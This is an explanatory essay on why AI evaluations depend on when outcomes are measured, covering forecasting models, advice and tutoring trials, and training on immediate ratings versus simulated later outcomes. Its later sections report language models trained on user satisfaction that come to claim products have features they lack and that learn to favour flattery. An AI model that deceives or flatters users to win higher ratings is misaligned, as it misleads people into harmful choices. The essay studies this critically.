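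At 16 weeks, however, the number of cases exceeded the average model's 90% estimate 79% of the time. Models usually erred by forecasting too few cases, and more capable models made that error less often. Their poor average scores therefore probably come from a minority of huge overestimates. Several of the more capable models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three older Mistral models averaged about 400. Without the Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks shrank from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer significant. A hospital that discarded obviously impossible forecasts might rank the models quite differently.

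Merrill and colleagues found no reversal for influenza, which also comes in waves. Evidently, a rise and fall in cases doesn't always produce a reversal.

They did find the reversal for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those datasets because a break had occurred. In the shop example, this is like testing the two advisers only on products whose sales stopped growing. The cautious adviser would win every time, and the test would not measure how often bold forecasts fail in ordinary use. The hyperinflation data also cover only 12 episodes, and the housing data only 19 cities.

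Telling the models what the numbers measured eliminated the reversal for COVID-19 and reduced it for measles, housing and the synthetic epidemics. The reversal did not shrink for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. People who ask an AI for a forecast almost always say what it is about, so these results are closer to normal use than those with unlabelled numbers.

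The epidemic, measles and economic experiments also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have produced forecasts in which the growth ended. The researchers reran three of the strongest models on part of the measles data with extended reasoning, and the long-range correlations changed by less than 0.03. In the game, where models used their default settings, the correlation among the 11 models that reasoned was −0.56 at the longest lead time, which was not quite significant with so few models. Low reasoning effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal. But the most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody has shown whether the stronger models released since make the same mistake.

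### Typhoon Khanun

A weather model's ranking can change with lead time, as it did for Typhoon Khanun, which made two sharp turns within five days near Japan's Ryukyu Islands in 2023. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of the storm's position by Pangu-Weather, two physics-based models and the forecasters of three weather agencies. The table gives their average errors in kilometres.

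| Lead time | Pangu-Weather | Physics-based models | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–48 hours | 58 | 51–55 | 77–83 |
| 72–96 hours | 189 | 123–175 | 207–213 |
| 120 hours | 380 | 228–318 | 385–443 |

Pangu-Weather roughly matched the physics-based models for the first two days and fell behind from the third. The gap widened, but the ranking didn't reverse, because Pangu-Weather was never ahead. A buyer who had seen only the errors for the first two days would still have thought the choice of model hardly mattered.

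A single storm is weak evidence, and the results across more storms are mixed. Xu and colleagues studied 104 storms from 2020 to 2024. On the 14 that turned suddenly, the average errors of Pangu-Weather, an AI model, were 9.4% larger than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. They were 13.5% smaller on the 83 ordinary storms and 32.9% smaller on the seven that looped. For the looping storms, Pangu-Weather's errors ranged from 53 to 241 km as lead time grew, and ECMWF's from 41 to 403 km, so Pangu-Weather seems to have been less accurate at the shortest lead times and much more accurate at the longest.

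Fourteen storms are too few to settle the comparison. If two models were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least 10 of 14 storms about 18% of the time. Forecasters also can't know in advance which storms will turn, so they can't switch models for those.

Even a whole season of forecasts from one ocean can lead to the wrong conclusion about another. In their *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues at the US National Hurricane Center compared the centre's official forecasts for 2025 with those of Google DeepMind's AI model. The AI model was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and better from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues also note that a few very bad forecasts raise the average errors.

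Models newer than Pangu-Weather do better at the lead times where it fell behind on Khanun. Over 73 storms, *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports errors along the storm's path of 133 km at three days and 283 km at five, against 167 km and 348 km for ECMWF's model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's FGN forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it underestimated the strongest winds.

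### Choosing a model from a short-range leaderboard

Some forecasting leaderboards have very short lead times. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces one whose questions resolve the next day and describes another, FutureX, with lead times of at most a week. A high rank on either is good evidence about a model's forecasts for the coming week. It is weak evidence in the model's favour for yes-or-no questions further ahead, since more capable models had better Brier scores at all seven lead times in the game. It provides very little evidence about how well the model will forecast the size of something that is growing quickly, and the top-ranked model could be the worst choice for that task.

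A buyer also can't correct for this by assuming that the model that is better at short lead times will always lose ground at long ones. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for forecasting series of numbers, the errors of large general-purpose models grew by 31–37% from the shortest lead time to the longest, and those of models trained for the task grew by 15–34%. But *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models gained on classical methods as lead times grew. For a fund that tracks the US stock market, both kinds of model had errors of about 0.8% one day ahead. At 252 days, the best general-purpose model's error was 8.3%, compared with 9.7% for a simple trend forecast. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) reports an influenza model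 that ranked fourth at one week and seventh at four weeks.

The buyer therefore needs scores at the lead time of the decision, on the same kind of quantity, and with a measure that reflects how much harm a large error would do. Where no such scores exist, some checks are still easy. The shop owner can tell the model what the numbers represent, ask for high and low estimates as well as a best guess, and compare them with what would happen if growth slowed. If she plans to order stock up to the 90% estimate, she should first check that it doesn't exceed the number of people who could buy the product.

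## Advice and tutoring measured at once and weeks later

The shop owner asked for help after a quarrel, and most of her later recovery would have happened without the advice. How much this recovery inflates the apparent benefit of the advice depends on how long afterward the outcome is measured.

### Recovery that would have happened anyway

Suppose business owners average 20 points on a stress questionnaire, and those who ask an AI adviser for help average 30 on the day they ask. If those who ask are usually no more stressed than other owners, their expected score on a later date, without any advice, is 20 + r × 10, where r is the correlation between scores on the two dates. This is damped persistence again. In the invented figures below, r is 1 after an hour, 0.6 after a month and 0.3 after six months.

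| Time since asking | Average without advice | Average with advice | Improvement since asking | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 26 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 months | 23 | 23 | 7 | 0 |

The advice helps a little at first and not at all after six months. The improvement would appear to more than triple over the same period if we counted only the owners who took the advice.

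Owners whose stress is always high would recover less, so researchers can't subtract a standard amount for recovery. They need a randomly chosen control group that lasts as long as the follow-up. Many trials put the control group on a waiting list and give it the product at the end, and after that nobody can measure the product's effect.

### The AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, ran a trial that measured people right after they talked to an AI and again weeks later (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

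The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the topic the person had chosen. These versions differed in the model's safety instructions, whether it suggested concrete actions, and whether it could see the person's answers and other details. In the ninth, the control, people talked about their hobbies and interests.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal topic, 75.6% reported following the model's advice. Giving the model personal information raised this rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The model also made suggestions to the hobby group about their hobbies, and 59.5% of that group reported following them. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed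 the advice.

The researchers trained a small AI model to rate the safety of the advice, using the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and counsellors. The model distinguished safe replies from clearly harmful ones with 96% accuracy. It screened every reply before the participant saw it, and if it flagged one, the system wrote another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one of these replies.

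These figures may be too low, because they count only harmful replies that the filter caught. They also measure only how the advice looked when the model gave it, and advice that follows professional guidelines can still turn out badly for the person who takes it.

For well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal topic scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started (interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The paper's abstract calls this a temporary reduction in well-being, but it is relative to a group whose mood had improved after a pleasant chat. By the follow-up, well-being was roughly back to its starting level in both groups.

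An evaluator who stopped at the end of the conversation would have concluded that talking about hobbies was better for people, but the later measurement does not support that conclusion. The two intervals overlap, so the evidence that the gap was small at the follow-up is stronger than the evidence that it had shrunk.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this doesn't show that the advice worked. In the control group, people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies showed at least as large an advantage over those who hadn't. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

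Over the two to three weeks, roughly 6–8% of people got noticeably worse on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire and crossed the threshold for a possible clinical problem. The rate was about the same in the advice groups and the hobby group. Without the hobby group for comparison, a newspaper could also have wrongly reported that AI advice harms one user in fifteen.

Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial covered one country and one model, which is now old. Each participant had a single conversation, with a filter that ordinary products lack, and most were not in crisis. Because everyone talked to the AI, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

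Two to three weeks is also too short to judge much of the advice people ask for. Someone who leaves a job to retrain may be worse off for a year and then better off for the next twenty. Even over that longer period, a general well-being score could miss the benefit of a good decision.

### Mental-health apps over six weeks and six months

Trials of apps designed for mental health have had more positive results. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied Mindsurf, an app whose AI agent uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning unhelpful thoughts. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress, gave a random half free access and surveyed everyone after one, two and six months.

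The women with access had better mental health than the control group, by about 0.30 standard deviations at one and two months and 0.25 at six months. A gain of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Across the three surveys, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group.

The researchers also asked the women every week to choose a happy, neutral or sad emoji. In the first week, those with the app were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy one. The gap peaked at around 20 points in weeks four to six and then narrowed without closing. A one-week trial would therefore have found only half of the peak benefit. (These weekly figures are less certain than the surveys, because more women with the app stopped answering.)

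Most of the benefit lasted even though the share of women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 10% in the 26th. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women kept habits they had picked up, such as better sleep routines. A company that judged the app by how many people still used it after six months would have concluded that it had failed.

The control group had no app, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to improve. To check whether women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the team told some of them the study's main hypothesis. Telling them didn't make the measured effects larger, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a placebo effect. The control group received the app after six months, so the trial can't measure longer-term effects.

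*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three US institutions. The students answered surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. Those with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six.

Loneliness fell in both groups, presumably because students were making friends, but it fell faster among those with the app. Mindfulness stayed level among students with the app and declined in the control group. Comparing only the app users before and after would therefore have exaggerated the app's effect on loneliness and missed its effect on mindfulness.

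The evidence for Flourish is weaker than for Mindsurf. Only about half of the dozen or so outcomes improved significantly, most of them narrowly. Depression, anxiety and stress did not improve significantly. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app, and a third held shares in it.

Neither result contradicts the AI Security Institute's. Weeks of access to an app are a much larger intervention than one conversation, and the women in Mexico had more distress to relieve. The control groups also differed. If people benefit simply from talking to a friendly AI, the hobby group in the UK got that benefit too, while the control groups in the app trials did not.

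### Chatbots and loneliness over a year

The evidence on effects over a full year is observational. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. People who had increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Isolated people also tended to use chatbots more later on.

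The link from chatbot use to isolation is based on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Following people over time can show which change came first, but not whether it caused the other. Someone going through a divorce might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier by July, but the divorce could explain both. This is why Folk, in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, warns against calling the pattern a spiral.

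The same article reports a two-week trial with 300 new university students by researchers at Folk's lab. Students who messaged a supportive chatbot every day became about 2% less lonely, the same as students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted another new student became about 9% less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, says people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot. That immediate benefit doesn't seem to build up over two weeks.

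In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice for four weeks, in personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assignments had no significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, as 404 Media notes, but they had chosen how much to use it, so this finding, unlike the first, is only correlational.

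The causal finding also applies only to different ways of using a chatbot. All 981 people had one, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of having one.

### When students lose access to the AI

The measured effect of AI tutoring can change from positive to negative. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without notes or laptops.

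Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a tutor version that had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The remaining classes had only their books and notes. The table uses results from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and adds each estimated effect to the control group's average score out of 100.

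| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly change exam scores.

The students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the change from a gain to a loss came from removing the AI, not from the passage of time.

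The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. The researchers think students used it to get answers instead of working through the problems. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" They did not believe they had learned less, so ratings collected at the end of the lesson, like those developers use to train models, would not have shown the harm.

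Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, got a different result. They had 334 university students prepare for an exam. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. Unrestricted access also worked better than making students read without the AI first, which is evidence against the idea that easy access to AI always makes students put in less effort.

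### Tutoring over weeks and terms

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in about half their maths lessons, with students working in pairs. Scores in those classrooms ended 0.26 standard deviations higher than in the others. The interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google makes Gemini, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

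The eight weeks refer to how long students used Gemini, and the delay before the final test was much shorter. The programme ended on 5 December 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, lists 10 December as the end of data collection. Even in schools that had started early, students took the final test no more than about two weeks after their last lesson with Gemini. Nobody yet knows how much of the gain they would have kept until the following summer.

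*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in a one-term trial of 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Among classes in the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

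Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimated the loss at 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. They found zero or negative effects on homework scores, so there was no early gain that later reversed.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations had fallen on the users, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average. That would move a typical student to the bottom 3% of the class, which isn't believable for a chatbot that many users opened only once.

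Offering the assistant may have affected students who never used it, perhaps by changing how their instructors taught. Or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which can easily happen with only 30 instructors. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward answers instead of just giving the answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an AI tutors students regularly.

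*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a three-semester trial with 7,200 students, in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The tools improved learning but did not change students' engagement or satisfaction with the courses.

### Why outcome delay cannot explain the differences

The table lists these results roughly by how long students used the AI. The figures for Turkey are the exam effects divided by the spread of the control group's scores.

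| Trial | Period of AI use | Effect on exam, test or grade (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Part of a 90-minute session | −0.2 |
| Turkey, tutor version | Part of a 90-minute session | 0.0 |
| Fischer and colleagues | One study period | +0.23 |
| Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | +0.26 |
| Maryland | 1 term | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | University terms | Positive |

Gains and losses from AI tutoring both appear after a single study period and after a whole term. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general pattern of early help and later harm, which Fischer's trial and the Maryland results might suggest on their own, or the reverse, which the results from Turkey and the 19 universities might suggest.

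The trials differ in many other ways that could matter more than when the results were measured, including the students' ages, the subject, how much they used the AI and whether it gave them answers. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the AI, while in Maryland most students ignored it. Course grades also measure something different from a single maths test.

Comparing heavy and light users within one study doesn't solve the problem either. Barshay describes an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. They may have been more motivated, and might have done as well with a workbook.

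### What repeated measurements would show

To measure the effect of outcome delay, researchers have to test the same randomly assigned groups more than once and change nothing else. Suppose students who practised with an AI tutor have these average scores relative to a control group that never had it:

- **at the end of the lesson, with the AI:** 20 points higher
- **at the end of the lesson, without the AI:** 5 points lower
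- **a month later, without the AI:** 2 points lower

The students' advantage over the control group fell by 25 points as soon as the AI was gone, then rose by 3 by the last test. Without the middle test, researchers would see only a 22-point drop over a month and might attribute it to forgetting. Both groups probably forgot some of the material during the month, so the control group has to take the later test as well.

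Taking a test also helps people remember what was in it, so an early test can change the result of a later one. Researchers can check for this by giving some randomly chosen students only the later test.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this design in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They recorded how more than 6,000 middle-school students did in maths practice and tested them again a week later. Some students had to master an exercise before moving on. This rule made them more likely to get three answers in a row right during practice, but did not by itself improve their scores a week later. The most encouraging later scores came from students who had both the rule and AI help, though that gain was only marginally significant.

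Researchers can also separate the effect of continued use from the effect of time by randomly varying when people lose access. After three months of the Mexican trial, Angelucci and colleagues withdrew everything except the mood diary from some of the women and let the others keep the full app for three more months. The longer access increased total use by 39%, but at six months the women who still had the AI agent were not doing detectably better than those who had lost it three months earlier. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than a six-month result from people who could still use the app.

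## Immediate ratings and other early proxies

Trials that follow people for months are slow and expensive, so developers of AI assistants rely heavily on ratings they can collect at the end of a conversation. They also use such ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare or rate replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this assumes what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later.

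An immediate rating can be reliable for some outputs, such as a joke, which only has to make the listener laugh. But when a shop owner asks which label printer to buy and rates the answer "very helpful", she is predicting that the printer will work. Her prediction depends largely on what the adviser told her, so the adviser can get a better rating just by making her more optimistic.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

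Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this argument into symbols. The user's utility is the sum of everything good or bad that follows the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, r is how good the result is for them, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z, which affects what they do next. There are two ways to average it:

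- **foresight value:** the average of EU(s, z) when s follows the user's own beliefs after the conversation, b(s | z)
- **hindsight value:** the average of EU(s, z) when s follows a simulator's beliefs, P(s | w), where the simulator's information w can leave out the conversation

The two formulas differ only in whose beliefs about the world they use. Suppose a printer has a 30% chance of working with a shop owner's till. Buying it is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest adviser tells her the odds and she buys nothing, so both values are 0. A second adviser assures her that the printer is compatible, so she believes it has a 90% chance of working and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training on hindsight value rather than foresight value therefore rewards honesty instead of false assurance.

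Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the user makes a choice, a simulator predicts what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The model can therefore learn from the consequences of a bad purchase without anyone experiencing them.

### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a simulated customer choose among three products. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features, and some entries were blank. A larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, compared pairs of chatbots to produce the training feedback, and simulated the outcomes.

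The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose but utility fell. One of the trained models, Llama-2-7B, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought a product that lacked the feature they needed. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the evaluator saw simulated outcomes before giving feedback, the same model reached a utility of +0.18.

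For restaurant recommendations and course advice as well, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training with simulated outcomes raised utility.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person shopped for an item with a set requirement, rated the chatbot, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

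| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second model.

The differences in the other rows are large, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. The typical participant finished in about five minutes, so the second rating shows what happens when people learn the truth within minutes of getting the advice. Someone who discovers a printer's faults after three months may have forgotten what the adviser told them, or may blame the manufacturer.

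### If the simulator is wrong

The argument depends on the simulated outcome being independent of what the AI told the user. If the simulator's prompt includes the conversation and its output reflects the chatbot's claim about 8K resolution, it will predict that the customer is very happy with the wrong television. Leaving the conversation out of the prompt prevents this. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes then do little harm, because the AI has no incentive to distort predictions that its words can't affect.

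This is only partly right. The AI can't make the simulator more optimistic, but it can still score higher by lying if the simulator is already too optimistic. If the simulator gives the label printer a 60% chance of working instead of the true 30%, the hindsight value of the false assurance is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. This is higher than the value of an honest answer, so training would again reward the lie. Independence protects only against errors that the adviser creates, so the simulator must also be accurate enough to rank the choices correctly.

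The researchers tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes of its own advice. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This is encouraging, but a simulator with access to a list of features can easily predict whether a television has 8K resolution, and no such list exists for whether someone should leave their job.

The evaluator can also miss part of the outcome. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 dishwasher did, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, and the evaluator had no information about the cheaper option. The true utility was 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, so the harm was much smaller than that of an unsuitable purchase, but the training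 did little to discourage it.

The simulation is also limited by how far ahead it runs. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in one step. Suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.99 and monthly results range from 0 to 1. The total can then be as high as 100, and the bound after a year is 0.99^13 × 100, or about 88. A year of simulated outcomes therefore guarantees very little about a decision with lasting effects, such as a career change, although the first month reveals nearly everything about a purchase such as a television.

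### Evidence from newer and larger systems

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny by current standards. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem further, but it is not an independent replication because largely the same team used the same trained models. When a product lacked the requested feature, Llama-3-8B claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 67.9% afterwards. When the feature's status was unknown, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that they still mostly tracked the truth, but that its claims reflected them less.

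Live products provide more independent evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots in production, reports that models built to predict a thumbs-up agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often pressed the button after a final answer but not after a useful clarifying question, which favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the models learned to reward flattery. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking replies.

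Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Waiting for a later rating would help much more with the users who regretted their actions, since they had noticed the harm, than with those who had adopted a false belief.

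These ratings can't show that users would have preferred a worse answer to a better one, because each person rated only the conversation they had. Commercial training also draws on more than users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to bring out such behaviour. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither reduced the behaviour nor increased it substantially. The very large effect in the shopping experiment is therefore best treated as a warning about what training only for satisfaction can do. Estimating the effect's size in products people use would require an independent test on a current model.

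### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. They often use a proxy such as tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding condition for a valid proxy. Let W be the treatment, S the proxy, Y the later outcome and X what is known about the person beforehand. Then:

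P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Once researchers know someone's proxy result and background, also knowing which treatment they had should not improve predictions of the outcome. Practice scores fail this test in the Turkish tutoring trial, where students who used a plain chatbot scored higher in practice but lower in the exam.

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures in *The Surrogate Index*. They first use past records to estimate the average later outcome for people with early results s and background characteristics x, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. In a new experiment, they use this estimate to predict each person's later outcome, then compare the average prediction with and without the treatment.

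Suppose past records show that each extra point on a test of financial understanding predicts £10 more monthly profit a year later, and each extra hour of planning per week predicts £20 more. If the shop owner's adviser raised understanding by three points and weekly planning by half an hour, the predicted gain would be £30 + £10 = £40 a month.

The prediction equals the true average effect under three assumptions. Treatment assignment must be as good as random after accounting for background. The early measures must together meet Prentice's condition. The relationship between early results and later outcomes must be the same in the new experiment as in the past records.

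Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how the first six quarters of employment data predicted employment over nine years. The resulting estimate for Riverside was close to the one from the long-term results they had set aside, and its standard errors were 35% smaller.

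That is a strong result for one kind of programme, helped by how similar the early and late measures were. It is less reassuring for conversation ratings, which measure something different from the outcome. Checking Prentice's condition also requires long-term outcomes for people whose treatment is known, and the proxy was meant to make that data unnecessary.

### How a good correlation can hide a harmful treatment

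A proxy can predict the outcome for individuals and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. In an invented example, 200 shop owners ask for advice about expanding. Half, chosen at random, get a plain adviser and the rest get a reassuring one. The outcome is whether each business is doing well a year later.

| | Plain adviser | Reassuring adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied at the end of the conversation | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
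| Doing well, among the satisfied | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Doing well, among the dissatisfied | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Doing well, overall | 60 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Satisfied owners do better than dissatisfied ones, whichever adviser they use. Across both groups, 61% of satisfied owners do well, compared with 35% of dissatisfied owners. But the reassuring adviser raises satisfaction by 40 percentage points and lowers the share of owners who do well by 14 points.

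An analyst who applied the plain adviser's link between satisfaction and success to the second group would predict that 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of that group would do well, a gain of 16 points instead of the actual loss of 14. The prediction is wrong because Prentice's condition doesn't hold here. Satisfied owners have an 80% chance of success with the plain adviser but only 50% with the other.

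A treatment can improve an early proxy but worsen the outcome associated with it, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug, and later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

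The paradox can arise in at least three ways. The treatment may cause harm without acting through the proxy, as when reassurance leads owners to borrow too much. Something else may affect both the proxy and the outcome. For example, owners with healthy businesses may be happier with any advice and also more likely to succeed. Or the treatment may improve the proxy for some people and affect the outcome for others.

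Such reversals seem to be uncommon in online products. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

The exceptions they list include changes to content quality. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, most measures of their activity were higher after one month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and overtook that of a comparison group within three months.

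Flattering advice looks more like clickbait than a typical product change, so the reassuring average may not apply to it. The platforms also mostly used early usage or revenue to predict later usage or revenue. People can keep using an adviser that is bad for them, and a two-month test of usage would not detect the harm.

### Validating a proxy for AI advice

To validate a proxy, researchers need several randomised trials that measure both the proxy and the later outcome. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the standard method in cancer research. Researchers plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the proxy on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the proxy predicts well which treatments work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that proxies usually pass the easier test of predicting which patients will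 do well, but less often predict which treatments work.

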